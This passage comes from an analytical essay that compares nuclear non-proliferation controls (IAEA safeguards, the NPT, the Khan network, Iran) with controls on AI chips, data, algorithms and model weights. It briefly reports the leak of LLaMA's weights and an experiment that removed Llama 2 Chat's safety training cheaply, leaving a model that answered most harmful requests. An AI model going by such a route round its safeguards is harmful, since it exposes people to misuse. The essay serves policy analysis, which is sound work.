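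### What American intelligence got wrong

After the Second World War, the United States and Britain also tried to control uranium ore. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how a joint trust took control of foreign sources of high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, to keep it from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had to use ore that often contained only 1–2% uranium, but this was not a serious obstacle. Getting 10 tonnes of uranium takes at least 1,000 tonnes of 1% ore instead of 20 tonnes of 50% ore, and a large country can easily mine that much.

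CIA analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed few Soviet uranium deposits. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only 3–5 tons a year, and the only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal. The shipments implied that Soviet factories could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that Soviet reserves could not support such a large programme and kept to their earlier estimates. In fact, Soviet miners had been working usable deposits in the Ural Mountains since at least 1946.

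In 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The CIA repeated this projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Besides misjudging the ore supply, the analysts made the mistake, according to Steury, of basing their timetable on the American project, which had to discover everything for the first time. The Soviet Union could draw on published American information, spies and German scientists, and it already knew that a bomb would work. The episode shows that neither a shortage of good ore nor secrecy could hold back a determined industrial state for long.

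### Knowledge was a weaker barrier

Officials wondered whether smaller countries, which had fewer spies and scientists, could develop a nuclear weapon without secret information. To find out, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment in 1964 and asked young physicists from outside the weapons programme to work only from open sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

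The physicists produced only a design on paper, and they were unusually able. James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well. He also argued that practical understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints. Lack of knowledge can therefore slow a weapons programme, but it doesn't explain why so few countries have the bomb. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material the biggest barrier to proliferation, though it agrees that design information still deserves protection.

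### Counting kilograms

Fissile material is also easier to monitor than knowledge, because inspectors can weigh it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. The table lists the significant quantity of each material and the IAEA's estimate of how long a country would need to turn that material into metal components. The IAEA assumes that the country already has all the necessary factories and has tested the processes.

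| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The world's mines produce more than 5,000 significant quantities of natural uranium a year, so inspectors could hardly prevent a country from obtaining one. They can do much more about the plants that turn uranium into material that could be used in a weapon within days. The IAEA therefore checks highly enriched uranium and plutonium most often. For highly enriched uranium, its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran.

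Inspections start from a country's own declaration of its nuclear material. At each plant, inspectors then check a sum much like a shop's stocktaking:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,017 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. The missing uranium may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it.

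Accounting works best for items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, and is less reliable for large flows of liquid or powder. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1% amounts to 8 kg, or one significant quantity. A country could try to remove a little plutonium at a time and hide the loss in the measurement error.

Seals and cameras help close this gap. Inspectors seal a container after measuring its contents, and if the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't have to measure everything again. Cameras record movements between visits. Both make it harder to use tricks the IAEA lists, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

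Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every item. If 10 of 100 containers hold dummies, opening 20 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. The number of sites is also manageable. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The choice of significant quantity is partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about who might want the material. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. He warns that if a country could make a weapon from less than the official amount, the system arguably has a gap.

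Secret plants are a bigger problem, because accounting covers only what a country has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then created the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is in force in about 140 countries.

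Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors still rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. Baker finds that the older inspection system repeatedly missed secret facilities, while the version with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would know about a violation that stayed secret. The countries most likely to cheat may also refuse the Protocol's stricter rules.

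### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946 the US government published the first plan for controlling nuclear materials, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report argued that inspectors could not enforce a ban on weapons if countries ran their own enrichment plants and reactors, because these have both peaceful and military uses. It proposed that an international authority control the mines and run all the dangerous plants, so that if a country seized a plant, the others would have a clear warning long before it had a bomb.

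The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first. Neither side changed its position, and the plan failed. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that the plan had little chance during the Cold War. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was certain in hindsight that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

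From the 1950s, the US government's Atoms for Peace programme supplied other countries with civilian nuclear facilities, and many countries began to plan enrichment or reprocessing plants. The United States and the Soviet Union were both concerned about the growing number of potential nuclear powers, so they worked together with other countries to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

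The treaty is a bargain between two groups. The five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. If they join, they agree not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

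The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed taking dangerous plants away from national governments, but the NPT lets governments keep them. A member may enrich uranium as long as inspectors can check what happens to it, and may leave the treaty with three months' notice. Robichaud points out that a country can therefore obey the rules and still come very close to having a weapon.

India exposed another weakness in 1974, when it tested a bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. These controls work because few countries make the specialised equipment, and if those countries agree, they can slow many buyers.

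### Twenty-five forecast, nine in fact

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these nine had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel had them by then. India tested a bomb in 1974, and South Africa built six before dismantling them. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any. McNamara also expected many more countries to follow as weapons became two to five times cheaper.

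Other forecasters were just as pessimistic. A survey by Moeed Yusuf, which Robichaud cites, found that the overwhelming majority of studies between 1949 and 1964 considered the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey claimed that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so. He had few cases to go on, since France had become only the fourth country to test a bomb early that year. After India's test, the CIA listed ten countries that might be next. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since.

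Some of these forecasts helped prompt the measures that reduced the danger, so the fact that they were wrong does not show that the danger was imaginary. Their main mistake was to assume that countries would build weapons as soon as they could. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries now keep some ability to build the bomb as a precaution, and most have never used that ability.

### Where control failed

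India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so its ban on acquiring weapons does not bind them. The IAEA inspects only specific materials and facilities in these countries, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. A country outside the treaty can still buy some civilian equipment under safeguards while running a separate military programme.

A determined buyer can get around supplier controls, as Pakistan did. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought parts from companies in several countries, and it tested its first weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until the seizure of a shipment bound for Libya helped expose the network in 2003.

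Khan's network damaged the system because it sold the means of making fissile material, not the material itself. Once a country has working centrifuges and its own uranium, foreign suppliers have much less power over it. But Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan. Libya, for example, bought from him for years but gave up its programme without producing a bomb.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992, IAEA analysis of North Korea's plutonium showed that the country had separated more than it had declared. Years of negotiations followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspectors had found evidence of cheating 14 years before the test, so the failure was mostly one of enforcement. Other governments had plenty of warning but found no acceptable way to act on it.

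Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons also did little to limit the arsenals of countries that already had them. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. Later cuts came mainly from separate agreements and decisions by the two governments. The last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

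### Why most countries held back

Scarce materials cannot fully explain why most countries have no nuclear weapons. Japan has none, yet it holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, or over 1,000 significant quantities. Countries like Japan lack nuclear weapons mainly because they have chosen not to build them, rather than because of the obstacles.

But the difficulty of making fissile material gives other countries time to influence that decision. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The purchase was visible years before the plant could have produced any plutonium, and the United States pressured South Korea into cancelling it. If South Korea could have made a weapon quickly from ordinary goods, American officials might have learned about it too late.

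Alliances help explain why that pressure worked, because they reduced countries' need for their own nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. This explanation fits West Germany, Japan and South Korea well, but not Sweden, a neutral country that ended its programme, or Britain and France, which built weapons despite being American allies.

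Robichaud suggests that norms may matter even more. The NPT has 191 signatories, and all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have joined a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A country that joins can reassure its neighbours and make an arms race less likely. The norm's own effect is hard to measure, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most willing to sign treaties against them. But the norm may still help keep those countries non-nuclear when their governments change.

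Support for the bargain behind the norm has weakened. In May 2026, the third NPT review conference in a row ended without agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. The treaty remains in force, but its non-nuclear members have seen little progress on disarmament in return for their restraint.

Threats of sanctions and force make breaking the rules riskier. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria has not built a weapon, but Iraq expanded its secret programme after the attack. The threat of punishment may also deter countries from ever starting a programme, though there is no direct way to count the countries it deters.

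Iran is the largest test so far of using force to control nuclear materials. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, including Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began in February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025 or enter another enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year.

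Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By November 2026, they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The uranium was enriched to 60%, so it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium is unaccounted for. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports.

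The strikes probably made it harder for Iran to enrich more uranium, at least for a time, but they also made it harder to monitor the uranium it already had. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. Other governments may now fear that telling inspectors where their plants are will help an enemy choose targets. Force can destroy centrifuges, but somebody still has to find any enriched uranium that it doesn't destroy or capture.

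## How easy AI's inputs are to obtain and to withhold

Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, so a government that can't get any can't build one, however many physicists it employs. Critics of nuclear-style controls argue that AI depends on nothing comparable. A commentary on the subject, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), states that AI has "no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium". Its argument has three steps:

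1. The nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.
2. Fissile material fits this description. It is an excludable input, meaning that those who hold it can keep others from getting it.
3. AI has no such input. Anyone can copy the methods and the finished models, and chips leak across borders.

Afina and Lewis had made a similar argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They noted that inspectors can find even tiny traces of fissile material, whereas AI is "essentially software-based" and therefore difficult or impossible to contain.

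*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case on the other side. It agrees that algorithms, data and trained models are hard to control, but argues that chips are easier to control. It rates each input on how easily outsiders can detect it, withhold it and measure it, and on how few suppliers it has. Compute scores "high" on all four. For ease of withholding, algorithms score "low", while data and trained models score "medium". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, so their reliability depends on the evidence for each input.

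### Algorithms

An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of people can use it at once. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Since then, anyone with the skill to read the paper has been able to build one, and Google cannot take the idea back. Similarly, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

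Leading AI companies now publish much less about their methods than they once did. In 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it did not reveal even the size of GPT-4. Secrecy can give a company a large advantage. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a company that keeps two years of improvements to itself needs only a ninth of the compute that a rival using public methods needs to get the same result.

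That advantage lasts only as long as the secret, and rivals can hire away researchers, steal the method or discover it themselves. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method for training a similar model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

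Algorithms therefore resemble bomb designs. Determined governments could steal or work out either, but they would still need other inputs to produce a model or a bomb.

### Data

Most of the text that developers use is on the open web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that would take up 1.2 petabytes, which fits on 50 large hard drives. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages. Publishers can block new copying or charge for it, but they can't delete the copies that developers already have.

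Other kinds of data are easier to withhold. Developers pay people to write sample answers, label examples and grade a model's output. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that this market was worth $5 billion in 2023. Companies with popular AI products also have records of how millions of people use them, which outsiders can't download. A company can keep both kinds of data on its own servers for years.

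Private data may give a company an advantage, but it would be a poor basis for government control of AI. Too many people and firms produce it, and no inspector could tell how valuable a file is from its size. Developers can also use compute to make up for some missing data, which makes chips more important.

### Model weights

The weights that training produces are much easier to move than nuclear weapons or the materials for them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Training a frontier model costs about $500 million, but an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second can copy a file of that size in a little over two hours.

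In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Companies that sell access to a model without releasing it try to keep the weights on secure servers, but Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or employees could steal them anyway. The size of the file makes theft a little easier to detect. If a company limited all outgoing traffic from the servers to one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 12 days. A rival might also reproduce some of a model's ability without the file by training another model on its answers.

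Developers cannot undo the release of a model. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contrasts this with helping another country build a nuclear programme, which means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders. Intelligence agencies watch for such movements. Developers also cannot rely on safety training to keep a model safe after its release. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. The altered model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

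The most serious weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that somebody who steals a model's weights doesn't need the training data, the training algorithm or the huge amount of compute used to train it. A stolen bomb design, by contrast, is no use without fissile material, which the thief still has to produce. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the theft of weights.

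### How AI chips are made

Chips have to be manufactured, and the work passes through a few firms, most of which have very little competition.

| Step | What it involves | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Planning the circuits of a chip with billions of transistors | Nvidia, over 90% of graphics chips for data centres (2021–23) |
| Lithography machines | Building the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type |
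| Fabrication | Manufacturing chips to customers' designs | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacking memory chips so that the processor can fetch data quickly | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026, rounded) |

The figures for design and lithography come from Sastry and colleagues. Nvidia, an American company, designs chips but doesn't make them. The Dutch company ASML builds machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose shorter wavelength allows finer patterns than ordinary ultraviolet. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could produce advanced chips with older machines, though much less efficiently.

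TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips for cars and household goods, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of the most advanced chips was already about 90% in 2020. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), based on the market shares in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

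A single company makes the most advanced lithography machines. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. A government that wants to keep centrifuge parts from a buyer may therefore need the help of dozens of firms in several countries.

AI Frontiers calls this dominance temporary and expects Chinese companies to catch up. So far, fabrication has become more concentrated. TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), and has risen again since. The combined share of China's three largest contract chipmakers fell from about 9.7% in 2022 to 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, as UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) reports. But these are shares of revenue, and the AI boom has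 raised sales of the expensive chips that TSMC makes best, so a Chinese firm could improve its technology a great deal and still lose share. SMIC, the largest of the three, increased its sales by 20% that quarter, faster than any other company in the top ten.

Memory provides better evidence of catching up. CXMT, a Chinese company, raised its share of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build high-bandwidth memory, from 4% to 10% in a year, according to SBS's *마이크론, 2분기 D램 시장서 2위 SK하이닉스 '턱밑' 추격* (2026). The rise may not continue, since ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) puts CXMT's share at 9% in the next quarter. The market researchers it quotes expect more pressure on CXMT as its rivals begin to sell a new generation of high-bandwidth memory. They also expect memory to stay scarce because most major new factories won't open until 2028.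 So a buyer that the main suppliers refuse to serve can't easily find another source soon.

### Whether anyone can withhold chips

A developer has to own a chip or rent time on it, and whoever holds it can disconnect an unwanted user. A chip that is busy with one customer's calculations can't do another's. In these respects chips are much more like uranium than like software.

Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, and notes that monitors could detect both.

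Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is doing, though, since most host ordinary computing as well as AI. Some could also be hidden underground or inside other industrial sites, and small shipments of chips are even harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border officials can detect radioactive material with instruments but have no equivalent for chips. A successful training run also doesn't leave physical evidence the way a nuclear test does. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that American and British aircraft discovered the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters.

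Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026). These may make up a third of China's computing capacity. Even 290,000 of them, if they were in one place and did useful work 30% of the time, could match the total calculation used to train Grok 4 in less than ten weeks of running. In practice, smuggled chips go to many buyers, who would find it hard to combine them for a single training run.

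The range is also wide, with the high estimate more than five times the low one. Nuclear inspectors can usually account for declared material to within a few kilograms, but nobody has a comparable record of where AI chips are. Enforcement has begun to increase. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. The government is also investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, but had not announced charges against it. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*.

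Chip controls can tolerate much larger losses than nuclear controls can. If 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium goes missing, the country that has it may be able to make a bomb. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, by contrast, would take about 43,000 H100s three months if they did useful work 30% of the time. Smuggling therefore has to happen on an industrial scale to defeat the purpose of controlling frontier training. By Epoch AI's estimate, it has reached that scale, which supports AI Frontiers' assessment of how existing controls have performed. This doesn't show that better controls would fail, because governments have tracked chips far less closely than fissile material.

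Sastry and colleagues describe how developers who can't get the best chips may use larger numbers of weaker ones or rent chips in other countries. They also warn that restrictions give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Uranium ore is common and the difficult step is enrichment, so AI Frontiers is mostly wrong about uranium when it argues that nuclear technology is different because it depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Control over either chips or fissile material lasts only while few countries have mastered the difficult industrial process of making them.

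A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips do the processing, while data are what they process. A smuggled chip, like a smuggled centrifuge, can keep working for years. Restricting access to centrifuges slowed the nuclear programs of both Libya and Pakistan, but it did not stop Pakistan's.

AI Frontiers' objection about efficiency has no good nuclear equivalent, because the compute needed for a given level of AI performance may fall by two thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Sastry and colleagues accept that this trend gradually weakens control over any fixed level of capability. They reply that whoever has the most compute can use the same efficiency improvements to build better models, so the most capable ones should remain in few hands as long as scaling continues to work.

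Some dangerous models may need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. About 130 H100s could do that much computation in a month. A specialised model that helped to design a pathogen might need as little compute, in which case controls on large collections of chips would not cover it.

### Training a model and running one

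How well chip controls work depends on whether someone wants to train a new frontier model or run an existing one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights of the one-terabyte model described above takes 13 chips, or 16 in practice because manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight.

| | Training with 10²⁶ FLOP | Running one copy |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | about 43,000 for three months | 16 |
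| Power for the servers | about 55 megawatts | about 20 kilowatts |
| Price of the chips at $30,000 each | about $1.3 billion | about $0.5 million |

A small company could buy 16 chips and put them in an ordinary building. Smaller models need even less hardware. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up four gigabytes and runs on a laptop. No plausible system of chip controls could cover such machines. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of any controls to protect privacy.

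Running AI for millions of people takes far more chips than running it for a few tasks. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that running models accounted for 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and for 90% of machine learning work at Amazon's cloud business. A government with few chips could use stolen weights for a handful of important tasks, but it could not provide AI to a whole economy. It also couldn't run a million AI researchers at once, which would matter if large numbers of AI systems can achieve what no single system can.

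Having few chips may also lower capability, because reasoning models such as o1 give better answers when they can compute for longer. Someone with the weights but only 16 chips can still get those better answers, but has to wait longer or ask fewer questions.

The need for chips limits who can train frontier models or use them on a large scale, but it does little to stop someone from using released or stolen weights on a small scale. Nuclear controls don't have this gap, because every additional bomb requires more fissile material. A trained model can be copied any number of times, so if a company in one country publishes its model's weights, preventing other countries from training a similar model does little to prevent small-scale misuse.

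### Fissile material compared with AI's inputs

| | Fissile material | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a bomb or reactor | No, but chips wear out and become outdated | No | No | No |
| How visible is it? | Radioactive, and leaves traces | Large data centres are visible, single chips are not | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
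| Who produces it? | Fewer than 20 countries | One dominant manufacturer, which relies on one maker of advanced lithography machines | Billions of people | Thousands of researchers, with the best methods in a few companies | Tens of organisations at the frontier |
| How large is its civilian use? | Large for low-enriched fuel, tiny for weapons-grade material | Very large | Very large | Very large | Very large |

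The table shows why both sides can point to good evidence. Like the inputs to nuclear weapons, chips can't be copied, and this matters most for keeping them from others. Model weights are easy to copy, although few organisations can produce the best ones. The last row is a problem for controls on every AI input, including chips.

### Civilian use

AI Frontiers argues that AI is much more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and most governments manage without nuclear weapons, while nearly every industry has some use for AI. Withholding chips from a country therefore also denies it better medicine, software and scientific research. The country then has a strong reason to look for substitutes, and chipmakers have a strong reason to keep selling.

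Enrichment also helps inspectors tell peaceful uses from military ones. Uranium for weapons is far more enriched than the fuel for most power stations, so measuring enrichment can reveal a good deal about a plant's purpose. *Governability-by-Design*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a lucky feature of uranium that the Manhattan Project's scientists probably didn't foresee. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no similar marker. The same system may help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

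The size of a training run can partly serve as a warning sign, as enrichment levels do for uranium, because larger runs tend to produce more capable models. It indicates what a model might be able to do, but not how its owner intends to use it. A government could use run size to decide which developers to inspect, but banning large runs would stop many useful models along with the dangerous ones. Because AI has so many uses, controls on it block more legitimate work and are harder to justify, but governments can still withhold chips. Sastry and colleagues note that AI chips for data centres are a very small share of all chips, so restricting them would leave most computing unaffected.

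### Graded value

Even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, so the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to all or nothing. AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and aircraft carriers does. If a slightly older model can do most of what businesses, criminals and armies want, withholding the newest chips achieves much less than withholding plutonium.

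But because AI's value comes in degrees, imperfect controls are also more useful. Nuclear controls that let a country build one bomb have mostly failed with that country. If chip controls leave a rival with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have, the rival may still have weaker models or fewer copies of them. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls can delay a rival, which may be valuable even if the rival eventually catches up.

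Some uses of AI may have a threshold. Once an available model can guide an amateur through making a particular pathogen, a better one adds less to the danger. AI Frontiers also grants that superintelligence could bring an all-or-nothing advantage if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Klyman and Piliero, by contrast, list advantages that "don't plateau" as a way AI differs from nuclear weapons. That assumes the ceiling on AI capability is high, because a low one would eventually let latecomers catch up.

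### Controlling who builds and who uses

Klyman and Piliero agree with Sastry and colleagues that advanced AI needs finite physical inputs, and that governments could use chips to control who builds the best models. But they also agree with AI Frontiers that once developers have built those models, it will be nearly impossible to stop them from spreading or being misused. They also note that private companies dominate the field. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models, while governments built two.

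This position fits the evidence better than the other two, although "next to impossible" is too strong for models whose weights remain secret. Companies have kept the weights of many leading models secret for years. Whether they could keep them from a determined foreign intelligence service is much less certain.

Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can contain the models, so they want agreements on how governments may use them. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the American-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. Such agreements can work between governments that can watch each other and retaliate, but they would have little effect on a criminal who has downloaded a model.

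Hatz finds that comparisons with nuclear policy can be useful even where the technologies differ, since it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The lesson here depends on whom a government wants to exclude. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI chips have a "similar strategic weight" to uranium and that all countries have an interest in keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. Such groups would struggle to acquire 43,000 chips and the power to run them, so chip controls could probably stop them from training a frontier model. But they could acquire 16 chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues also call for much better protection of model weights, which may matter more against a small group than controlling chips.

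## How fast a given level of AI becomes cheap and widely held

The amount of plutonium or uranium in a nuclear bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed little in eighty years. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Today's official figures range from 4 to 8 kg, so the lowest is about a third less than the Nagasaki amount. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a third in less than five months.

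Fissile material has also become easier to make, but more slowly than AI of a given level. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the gas-diffusion plants they replaced, an improvement of about 8% a year over half a century. Controls on enrichment equipment can therefore stay useful for decades, while a limit on AI compute starts to go out of date as soon as it takes effect.

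### From 43,000 chips to a few hundred

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows how that requirement falls if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold or sixfold a year, the two rates Genewein and colleagues cite. Costs start at $500 million, roughly the price of a frontier training run, and fall faster than the FLOP requirement because compute per dollar also grows, by 1.5-fold a year.

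| Year | FLOP at threefold | FLOP at sixfold | Cost at threefold | Cost at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $111 million | $56 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $25 million | $6.2 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | $5.5 million | $690,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | $1.2 million | $76,000 |

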